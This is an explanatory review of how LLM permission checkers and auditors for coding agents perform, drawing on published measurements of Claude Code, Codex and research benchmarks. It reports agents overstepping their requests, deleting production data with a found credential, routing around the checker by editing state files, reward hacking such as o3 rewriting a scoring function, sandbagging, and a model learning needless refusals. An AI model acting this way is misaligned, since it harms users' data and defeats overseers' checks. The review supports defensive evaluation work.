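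The targeted audits worked in all three runs and needed only about half as many checks as the random ones. They worked because the training algorithm compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If *k* of the 16 attempts pass, the algorithm reinforces each pass in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{15(16-k)}{16k}}$$

This is 3.75 when only one attempt passes and 0.56 when 12 pass. A false success therefore influences the model nearly seven times as much when it is the only pass as when it is one of 12 passes, so catching it does more good.

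The penalty for detected cheating mattered as much as the choice of problems to audit. If every pass on a problem is false and the developer regrades them as ordinary failures, all 16 attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Li and colleagues gave detected cheating a lower reward than failure, so training discouraged it. With the ordinary failure reward, auditing the problems with the fewest passes left false successes at 46%, no better than auditing random problems (42%). Targeting the problems with the fewest passes also failed when the developer could audit only a tenth of the passes.

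Random audits are still the right way to estimate an agent's success rate, but an unbiased estimate isn't enough to change its behavior efficiently. In a second coding task, random audits did suppress cheating when each detected case received a much larger penalty to make up for the unchecked ones. But the resulting models scored 6 to 12 points lower on new problems than models trained with targeted audits. Both tasks had a reliable strong verifier, and Li and colleagues warn that training would push a model toward any blind spots in the verifier.

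### When the judge rejects good work

False rejections withhold reward from good behavior, but they often do less damage because the agent can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker reject every correct answer written in English. One model switched to Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic.

A judge that rejects good work on a whole topic can teach a model to avoid that topic. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know" for half a point. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that the model answered correctly, and a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about former-state capitals it had known before. It still answered questions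 about present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

Those few verdicts caused the refusals. With a more lenient grader, the model refused 5% of the questions about capitals when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when Yue and Vance changed only those 12 verdicts to rejections. The 12 questions made up 1.6% of the training set. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate didn't reveal the loss, and a majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it because the judges made the same mistake. False approvals in this study mostly affected only the questions they occurred on. Errors of either kind seem to spread when they follow a pattern that the model can recognize in new cases.

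The more damaging kind of error also varies by task. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) reports that correcting false successes removed 72% to 90% of the error in the training signal, while correcting false failures removed 9% to 25%. But in simulated household tasks, false failures were about twice as common as false successes. A customer-service agent could conceivably learn to refuse valid refunds, as Llama learned to refuse former capitals, but none of these studies tested that.

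### How far the results apply to deployed agents

A permission checker doesn't get worse just because an agent works under it, and an agent whose weights and instructions stay fixed can't carry what it learns from a block into the next session. So the training results matter for deployed agents mainly because developers may have trained them on a judge's verdicts before release. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes computer-using agents trained this way, and the study of phone agents found that less accurate judges produced less capable agents. Switching to another judge after release may not solve the problem. In Zhou's math experiment, the false-approval rate of a larger judge not used in training rose from 57% to 77%.

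Selection can also happen while an agent is working. A system might generate several plans and carry out the one its judge prefers, or an agent might reword a blocked request until it passes. Selection can also work through saved instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect every later task that uses it. People can read and remove such an instruction, unlike a change to the weights.

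The size of these effects in deployed agents is unknown. The experiments mostly trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on math, trivia and short programs, and none measured whether a permission checker approved more harmful actions afterward. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that judges approve stronger agents' failures more often. Training on judges' verdicts could cause this, but the paper didn't test that explanation. An operator who retrains an agent or rewrites its instructions should therefore remeasure the checker's false-approval rate on the new agent's actions.

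## Measurements of permission checkers in computer and data systems

Published false-approval rates for permission checkers vary widely, even for the same product. In OpenAI's own tests, the checker in its coding agent, Codex, approved about 10% of unacceptable actions. In an outside test of a later version, it approved 93%. Anthropic reported 17% for Claude Code, and outside researchers have found 54% and 81%. Most of the difference comes from how the testers chose the actions and how they decided which ones were unacceptable.

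### How Claude Code's checker decides

In auto mode, each action that the agent proposes goes through up to four steps, according to Anthropic:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file search, along with any specific commands the user has approved in advance. Advance approvals broad enough to let any program run don't count in auto mode.
2. Edits to files inside the project run without review.
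3. Everything else goes to the judge, including web requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The judge first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it sees no problem, the action runs.
4. If this fast filter flags the action, the judge reads the same material again and reasons before it answers. The second verdict is final.

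The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the judge to make a bad decision, and the outputs because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the judge sometimes lacks facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the judge can't determine whether the agent found the job ID in a query or made it up. When Anthropic included the explanations and outputs, the judge did worse on actions that overstepped the user's request. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

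The judge's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as irreversible deletion and turning off security logs. The judge checks the action against that list, then against a short list of exceptions, and then considers what the user authorized. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorize the agent to delete a batch of them. (A branch is a separate line of work on the same code.)

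### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic published these figures in March 2026:

| Error | Test cases | Fast filter alone | With the reasoning check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejections | 10,000 tool calls from employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False approvals | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its request | 6.6% | 17% |
| False approvals | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

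The reasoning check reviews only the actions that the filter has flagged, so it can release actions but cannot add blocks. It released about 95% of the acceptable actions that the filter had flagged and about 11% of the dangerous ones. The Youden index fell from 0.85 to 0.83, but the check can still be worth using. Among 10,000 actions of which ten are harmful, it would prevent about 810 needless blocks and let through one more harmful action. If a needless block costs $5, the check saves money as long as a harmful action costs less than about $3,900. If a needless block costs only a five-cent retry, that limit falls to about $39.

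The 17% figure is about nine of the 52 cases, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. If the judge tends to miss the same things people miss, its real false-approval rate is higher.

Most of these misses came from mistakes about consent. In one, the judge correctly identified that a command would overwrite the code's shared history but treated "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as permission for it. In other cases, the judge treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

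The March figures are for a judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. The judge also gets more information than before, such as which files have changed when a git command could discard unsaved work. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, but warns that it "does not guarantee safety". In a test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, auto mode approved 11% of 1,053 staged dangerous commands. Human testers caught far fewer of the commands than auto mode did.

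### Harm in real sessions

The August report also compared harm in real use under manual approval and auto mode. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 was equivalent to deleting rows from a business's live database. The agent caused harm of at least that severity without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower share at every other severity level tested.

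This is the only comparison here based on harm to real users, but it doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, so one group may have had more cautious users or riskier projects. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the share of all sessions with serious harm would be 0.063% for manual approval and 0.072% for auto mode, reversing the order. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates or how often the grading model was wrong.

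The comparison doesn't give the checker's false-approval rate either. To calculate that, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions the checker blocked, and some of the harm may have come from file edits the checker never saw. Counting blocks doesn't help unless someone checks whether the blocked actions were harmful. Anthropic says about 10% of auto mode sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a denial and takes this as evidence that the checker is useful, but most denials can be needless when harmful actions are rare.

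### OpenAI's Auto-review

Auto-review is a separate agent that judges the actions Codex tries to take outside its sandbox. It considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely impact. Trębacz and colleagues tested a version that ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

To measure how often Auto-review blocks requests needlessly, Trębacz and colleagues took requests that users had approved in OpenAI's internal traffic in March 2026. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. If the users were right to approve every request, its false-rejection rate is 0.9%. The true rate may be lower, because people often approve requests without reading them closely, so some of the denials may have been correct.

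Trębacz and colleagues measured false approvals with synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of cases in which the agent overstepped its request by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible, so its false-approval rate was 9.7%. It denied 99.3% of cases in which hostile text had misdirected the agent to run outside code or send data away. That share fell to 90.2% when the set also included destructive deletions and data tampering. They explain that most of the additional misses weren't serious and that researchers often agreed with Auto-review, which suggests that some labels were too strict.

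Synthetic cases were needed because internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, people would have to label about 50,000 randomly chosen actions to find 50 harmful ones. Synthetic cases require much less labeling, but nobody knows whether they are as hard to judge as real ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. It also notes that each step of a long task can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something the user would never approve. A false-approval rate for single actions doesn't measure such failures.

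### The first independent test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests whose limits were deliberately unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 routine maintenance requests, such as canceling old computing jobs, deleting stored files or restarting services. A typical request is to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The simulated system also contains similar jobs that belong to other people or other tickets. An answer key lists the targets the agent may change, which are those with the right ticket, owner and environment.

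The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus labeled each action safe or unsafe by comparing it with the answer key. One person independently labeled 50 of the actions and agreed with Claude Opus on 44. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing the six disputed labels would change the false-approval rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. This figure understates the uncertainty, because at the same rate of disagreement, about 30 of the 253 labels would be in dispute.

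| Actions | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the judge reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the judge | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The judge blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 32% of the safe ones, so its Youden index was about zero. Its verdicts on these requests gave essentially no information about which actions were authorized.

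More than a third of the actions never reached the judge. The agent often couldn't find the command it expected in the simulated system, so it edited the file that recorded the system's state. Auto mode lets such edits through because they can be reviewed in version control, but later review offers little protection if editing the file immediately changes a live system. How often this happens in practice depends on how many projects keep such files alongside their code.

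The judge seemed to respond to how sweeping or risky a command looked. It missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 78% when the request covered a wide range of targets, although the mix of tasks explains part of this gap. In environments described as high-impact, it blocked 25% of unsafe actions instead of 12%, but also 35% of safe ones instead of 9%. Ji and colleagues suggest that the judge reacts to signs of danger without checking that each target belongs to the user. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on, compared with 29.7% with no permission checks.

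### Rules that nobody stated

An action can be unacceptable because it falls outside the authorization scope, the set of things a user has permitted the agent to act on. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated whether checkers miss such actions because they judge badly or because they haven't been told the scope.

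Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, were tested on the AmPermBench requests and on banking and messaging tasks from another benchmark. This time ordinary code labeled the actions, marking an action out of scope if any target it named was missing from the answer key's permitted set. All 143 out-of-scope actions came from the maintenance requests.

| Product | Model behind the checker | False approvals | False rejections |
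|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | Qwen 3.7 Max | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones. The table can't be used to rank the products, because each checker reviewed only its own agent's actions, and Codex's agent overstepped far more often than the other two. The agents proposed an out-of-scope action in at most 3% of cases when the request named the exact target, but in 31% to 75% when it gave only a range of tickets and omitted the word "my".

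Yang and colleagues then sent the recorded actions back to the checkers without running them, changing one condition at a time. They first replaced each checker's model with a stronger one from the same company. False approvals rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 of 24 for Claude Code, but the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had refused all 197 requests that reached the reasoning step, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Needless blocks on the banking and messaging tasks rose from 23 to 134 of 224.

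Giving the judge more information about the targets didn't reduce false approvals either. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with the same procedure. The average false-approval rate was 58% with the usual inputs, 62% when the judge could also read the output of earlier tool calls, and 59% when it could see each target's current owner and status as well. The extra facts did reduce false rejections, from 25% to 16%.

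This appears to be because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor any tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. A judge that knows a file belongs to a colleague still can't tell that deleting it is out of scope unless it also knows that colleagues' files are off limits.

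For the next test, Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted environment, owner and project, or the protected branches. It didn't list the individual targets. These are the results for the same recorded actions:

| Product | False approvals, original request | With the scope stated | False rejections, original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
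| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell. A judge that had only become stricter would have made fewer false approvals but more false rejections, so the added sentence helped the checkers tell the two groups apart. The improvement in Codex's false rejections could be due to chance, because the samples are small and verdicts vary from run to run. Claude Code's checker reviewed the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

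Some of the remaining mistakes come from missing facts. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier query, which the checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read. In the common procedure, the false-approval rate for these cancellations was still 60% when the judge was given the rules, and fell to 4% when it was also given the tool outputs. Information about the targets therefore helps once the judge knows which rule to apply.

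In other mistakes, the judge understands a rule but fails to enforce it. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them. For 15 of the 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

Stating the scope had an even larger effect on the agents. When all three repeated the 128 maintenance tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, so the checkers had none to catch. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

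The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users will forget rules or state them badly, and Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

### Whether a missing rule is the judge's error

The companies and the outside researchers measured different things. Anthropic's 52 cases are actions that a person recognized as overreach, usually with enough evidence in the session to see why. AmPermBench is harder because it places permitted and forbidden targets side by side and often leaves out the rule that separates them. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates with Anthropic's 17%. The difference in difficulty also affects false rejections, which were 0.4% on Anthropic's everyday traffic and 32% on the benchmark. Ji and colleagues' overall rate also includes edits that the judge never reviewed, and the studies used different versions of the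 products.

Even a perfect reasoner can't reliably tell permitted actions from forbidden ones if it hasn't been given the rule that separates them. Suppose two deletions look equally acceptable to the judge, but an unstated rule permits one and forbids the other. If the judge approves such actions with probability *q*, its false-approval rate is *q* and its false-rejection rate is 1 − *q*, so its Youden index is zero for every value of *q*. The results of the three-product test roughly match this prediction, with indices of 0.09 for Claude Code, −0.03 for Codex and −0.11 for Qwen Code.

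These approvals should still count in an operator's estimate of expected harm, because a colleague's files are gone whether or not the judge could have known better. But treating them as poor judgment wrongly suggests a better model as the remedy, and a better model can't supply a rule that only the user knows. The 8% to 26% that remained after the rules were explicit is a better measure of judging ability.

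The other cases are partly the judge's error. Claude Code's checker is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized. For example, Anthropic says that if a user asks an agent to "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the checker should block it. By that standard, approving a guess is an error even if the guess is right. Following the standard strictly would also block many authorized actions, so when the scope is unclear, it is often sensible to ask the user. Yang and colleagues recommend asking but didn't measure how many questions it would take.

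The answer key may also be stricter than a real user would be. Someone who asks an agent to delete old files from a range of tickets might want all of them deleted. The benchmark is based on the assumption that they would not, and nobody asked real users what they would mean by such a request.

Organizations can state some rules in advance. In Claude Code's settings file, they can list the code repositories, storage areas and web domains they trust, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. They can also add their own rules about what to block. A rule such as "delete only jobs that belong to the person making the request" would cover many of the AmPermBench cases, provided the judge also has information about who owns each job.

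### When the permission is in writing

If missing rules explain most of the misses, judges should do much better when they can see the evidence of permission. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Operation, Different Permission* with 50 scenarios in which the action stays the same and only the evidence changes. For example, a refund is lawful while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden after a manager revokes it. Each scenario has two lawful versions and two forbidden ones, so a judge that approves or blocks everything gets half of them wrong. Three security experts labeled the 200 versions independently and agreed on 186 before discussing the rest.

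Two of the eight judges got all 160 test cases right. They were Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard, an OpenAI model built to apply written policies. Nemotron, a safety model from Nvidia, approved 58 of the 80 forbidden actions. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content rather than missing permission, approved 72.

A second test used 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control programs, which also supplied the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% of the requests correctly, with one false approval and ten false rejections. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests. Capable models can therefore apply written permission rules accurately, although the test covered single decisions and not long sessions with an agent.

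Jing and colleagues also found that many blocks came from unreadable reports rather than from the judge's decisions. In one setup, the judge had to return a detailed report in a fixed format, and the software blocked the action if it couldn't read the report. In the first run with Qwen3.5-9B, no forbidden action went through, but 58 of the 80 were stopped only because the report was unreadable, and just 10 of the 80 lawful actions ran. Forcing the output into a valid format raised the number of lawful actions that ran to 71, again with no forbidden actions approved. In three later runs with random variation, the repaired judge approved between zero and six forbidden actions.

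Claude Code also denies an action when its server returns no verdict, according to Anthropic. This is reasonable, but testers need to count these denials separately. Otherwise a judge that breaks down often will appear to have a low false-approval rate, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the three-product test.

When both judges, Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard, had to approve a request, they avoided Qwen's single false approval but rejected 171 lawful requests that Qwen alone would have allowed. About 37% of the requests in this test were forbidden. If only 1 in 1,000 were, the same error rates would mean about 100,000 additional false rejections for each false approval prevented. That estimate is very rough because it depends on a single false approval, but few operators would accept a ratio close to that.

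### Judging what a command does

Even with clear permission, a judge may not know what a command will do. Programmers often type "make clean" to remove temporary files before rebuilding a program. The command follows instructions in a file called a Makefile, which can contain anything. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects where an agent proposes the same command. In one, the Makefile deletes only the temporary build folder, but in the other it deletes the source code and its entire history. A judge that reads only the request and the command has to treat both cases alike.

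CAPER runs a command before judging it. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command in the workspace with network access turned off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and what it tried to send. The judge reads a short report of these effects along with the user's request. If the judge approves the command, the changes stay; otherwise, CAPER restores the saved copy and gives the agent the judge's reason for blocking it.

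Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks, SABER and YoloFS-Ext. SABER has 682 development tasks in which the obvious approach, or a misleading instruction in the project, can lead to harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run also destroys a file. Each dangerous task is paired with a safe one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| System | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
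|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 19.7% | 71.6% | |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The six existing systems in the comparison had harm rates of 14.8% to 21.2% on SABER and 35.3% to 94.1% on YoloFS-Ext. These are shares of tasks that ended in harm, so they also depend on what the agent proposed and can't be used as false-approval rates. Wu and colleagues ran Anthropic's auto mode with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the judge, so its results don't measure the product as customers use it. CAPER used the same judge, which makes the comparison between the two fairer.

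Showing the judge the observed effects mostly reduced false rejections. When the judge read the whole conversation but no effects report, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Asking a model to predict the effects cut harm to 3.9%, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because a prediction left it unsure. With the observed effects, harm was 7.8% and the judge blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. An operator who cares only about harm might do as well with predictions, but would face frequent interruptions.

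In one test case, the user asked the agent to run "make migrate", which should update the database's structure, but the command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it. CAPER's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the judge blocked the command because data had disappeared and there was no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the migration that the user needed.

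CAPER can undo changes only inside its isolated workspace. It turns off the network because it can't take back a sent email or a command that has reached a remote database. Many of the most serious actions need a network connection, so an operator would have to simulate the remote system or judge those actions some other way. If no rule covers deleting a colleague's files, CAPER's report can show that the files will disappear, but not whether the user was allowed to delete them.

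### Deletions of production data

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds. The company was a startup called PocketOS, and the agent was running in the code editor Cursor on a Claude Opus model. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), the agent found an access key in the code during a routine task. It used the key to reach the production database and deleted the data and the backups.

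One of Anthropic's examples of an agent going beyond its request is using a credential that it happened to find, so a permission checker should stop this kind of action. The incident shows how much a single action can destroy, but it can't count as a false approval because it isn't clear whether any judge reviewed the deletion.

During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 pods (small units of computing work) and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode, which acted as the judge, flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic published this case in a list of three successes, which can't show how many similar commands the judge has approved.

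## Experiments and records of people reviewing what a judge flags

Operators can have a person review the judge's decisions, either to check what it approves or to decide what happens to the actions it blocks. This corrects the judge's errors only if the person notices what the judge missed and doesn't undo its correct blocks. The most direct evidence comes from the August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic compared auto mode with human testers.

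### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where they responded to permission prompts for the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode's judge assessed the same commands.

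The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the judge stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one stopped a command that the other approved, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Judge blocked | Judge approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person like these testers reviewed everything the judge approved, and either of them could stop a command, together they would stop 943 commands, compared with 937 for the judge alone. That would raise the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the judge missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their errors had been independent of the judge's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6, which suggests that some commands are hard for both.

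Letting people overrule the judge's blocks could do far more harm than good. If people released blocked commands as often as the testers approved them, only the 137 commands that both the judge and the testers stopped would stay blocked, or 13%. That is a worst case, because the testers didn't see the judge's verdict and a warning would presumably make people more careful, though Anthropic didn't test by how much. The risk matters because auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. In some of those sessions the blocks are needless, but in others the agent is repeatedly trying something dangerous, and the decision then passes to a person, who is the weaker reviewer.

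Anthropic has removed this option for some actions. The judge should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Paid testers and real users

With 1,053 testers, the 95% interval around 13.6% runs only from about 12% to 16%, so the main uncertainty is whether the testers behaved like real users. They had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. But knowing they were being evaluated, though not on what, may have made them more careful.

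Anthropic was also testing its own product, in support of a decision to make it the default. The test used clearly dangerous commands, which suits a judge whose instructions list dangerous kinds of action and gives people little chance to use what they know about their own work, such as which jobs belong to a colleague. In the tests of unclear maintenance requests, most false approvals broke an unstated rule of this kind.

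Anthropic's 52 real cases of overreach suggest that this knowledge matters. People had caught all 52, and the judge missed about nine, so people working on their own projects do catch some overreach that the judge misses, though these cases can't show how often.

The report also omits how often testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their Youden index would be about 0.11, which is little better than approving everything.

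### Fatigue and rare dangers

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The judge's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may explain the testers' drop, but those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing them fewer prompts therefore wouldn't have brought their rate close to the judge's.

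Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The 97% figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them more closely, though many of those rejections may mean only that the user wanted the work done differently.

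People also miss things more often when those things are rare, even if they aren't tired. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, which Vivian Voss summarizes, trained observers searched the same images for targets that were sometimes common and sometimes rare. They missed about 7% of the common targets and at least 30% of the rare ones, and warning them about the effect didn't remove it. If the result carries over from searching images to reading commands, reviewers will miss a larger share of the dangerous ones as agents get safer. Real users may also do worse than the testers, who each saw a dangerous command within a single session.

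### From needless prompts to no checks at all

Needless interruptions can lead to false approvals later, because people find ways to avoid being interrupted. Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways that users of OpenAI's Codex do this. Some users approve commands they don't understand. Others write rules that approve whole classes of commands in advance. A "sizable minority" at OpenAI had approved every command that begins with "python", which can run almost anything. Others switch to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox and no approval prompts. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections turned off.

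Anthropic gives figures for Claude Code from June 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that amount to nearly the same thing. (Anthropic's wording leaves open whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.)
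- 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

The broadest of these rules, which auto mode ignores, apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a judge approves 11% of harmful actions, as in the tester experiment, but a quarter of sessions run without it. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, the share that run is

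$$0.75 \times 0.11 + 0.25 = 0.33$$

The overall false-approval rate is three times the judge's own. Suppose the operator makes the judge stricter, so that it approves 6% of harmful actions instead of 11% but blocks more harmless ones. If every session used the judge before, the change lets through more harmful actions than it stops once about 5% of sessions turn the judge off in response. An operator who tests only the judge would see the improvement but not the sessions that turned it off.

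The evidence for this chain is mostly indirect. The usage figures come from products that asked users about nearly every risky action, whereas a judge blocks few of them. Neither company reports an experiment that varied the number of needless blocks and measured what users did next. The same problem is better documented in hospitals, where staff stop responding to monitors that sound too often.

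People should be less likely to turn off checks if the judge interrupts them less often. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 actions would have interrupted the user under manual approval, while Auto-review interrupted only three times. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to turn off the checks. A direct test would compare how many sessions run unchecked before and after a company introduces such a judge, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published those figures.

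### AI auditors and the people who read their alarms

Some judges, often called auditors, read trajectories after the agent has finished, so people review a queue of alarms instead of answering permission prompts.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built a dataset called MALT to test such auditors. It contains 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks, and people checked 2,690 of them by hand. In 103 records, the agent engaged in reward hacking without prompting, trying to get around the limits of its task. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote a scoring function so that every submission would pass. MALT also covers sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but METR found no severe natural examples. It instead instructed a model to underperform, then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the agent's reasoning.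 METR says the resulting examples are often obvious.

METR's best auditors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehavior while falsely flagging 5% of benign records. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the records.

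A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives a catch rate of 98% for reward hacking and a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. That ratio depends on the base rate. For an auditor that catches 98% of misbehavior and raises false alarms on 5% of benign records, it works out as follows:

| Records with misbehavior | False alarms per 2,000 real catches | Alarms that are right |
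|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62 | 97% |
| 3.3% | 3,000 | 40% |
| 2% | 5,000 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 102,000 | 2% |

The first row is the share among METR's hand-checked records. METR warns that this share doesn't show how common such behavior is, because its staff went looking for it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives more realistic figures from 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of evading oversight, such as merging code without authorization, and about 2% contained a severe case of exaggerating success. METR tested different behaviors, though, and Zhang's figures depend partly on the errors of the judges that found the cases.

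Someone has to read every record the judge flags, whether or not the flag is correct. If each takes 15 minutes (an invented figure), finding one real case takes about 53 minutes when 2% of records contain misbehavior, and 13 hours when 0.1% do. Long records take much longer. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR had AI agents do much of the reading and spent roughly $400,000 on them. That averages about $300 per transcript, although the money also paid for analyzing 1.2 million file fragments.

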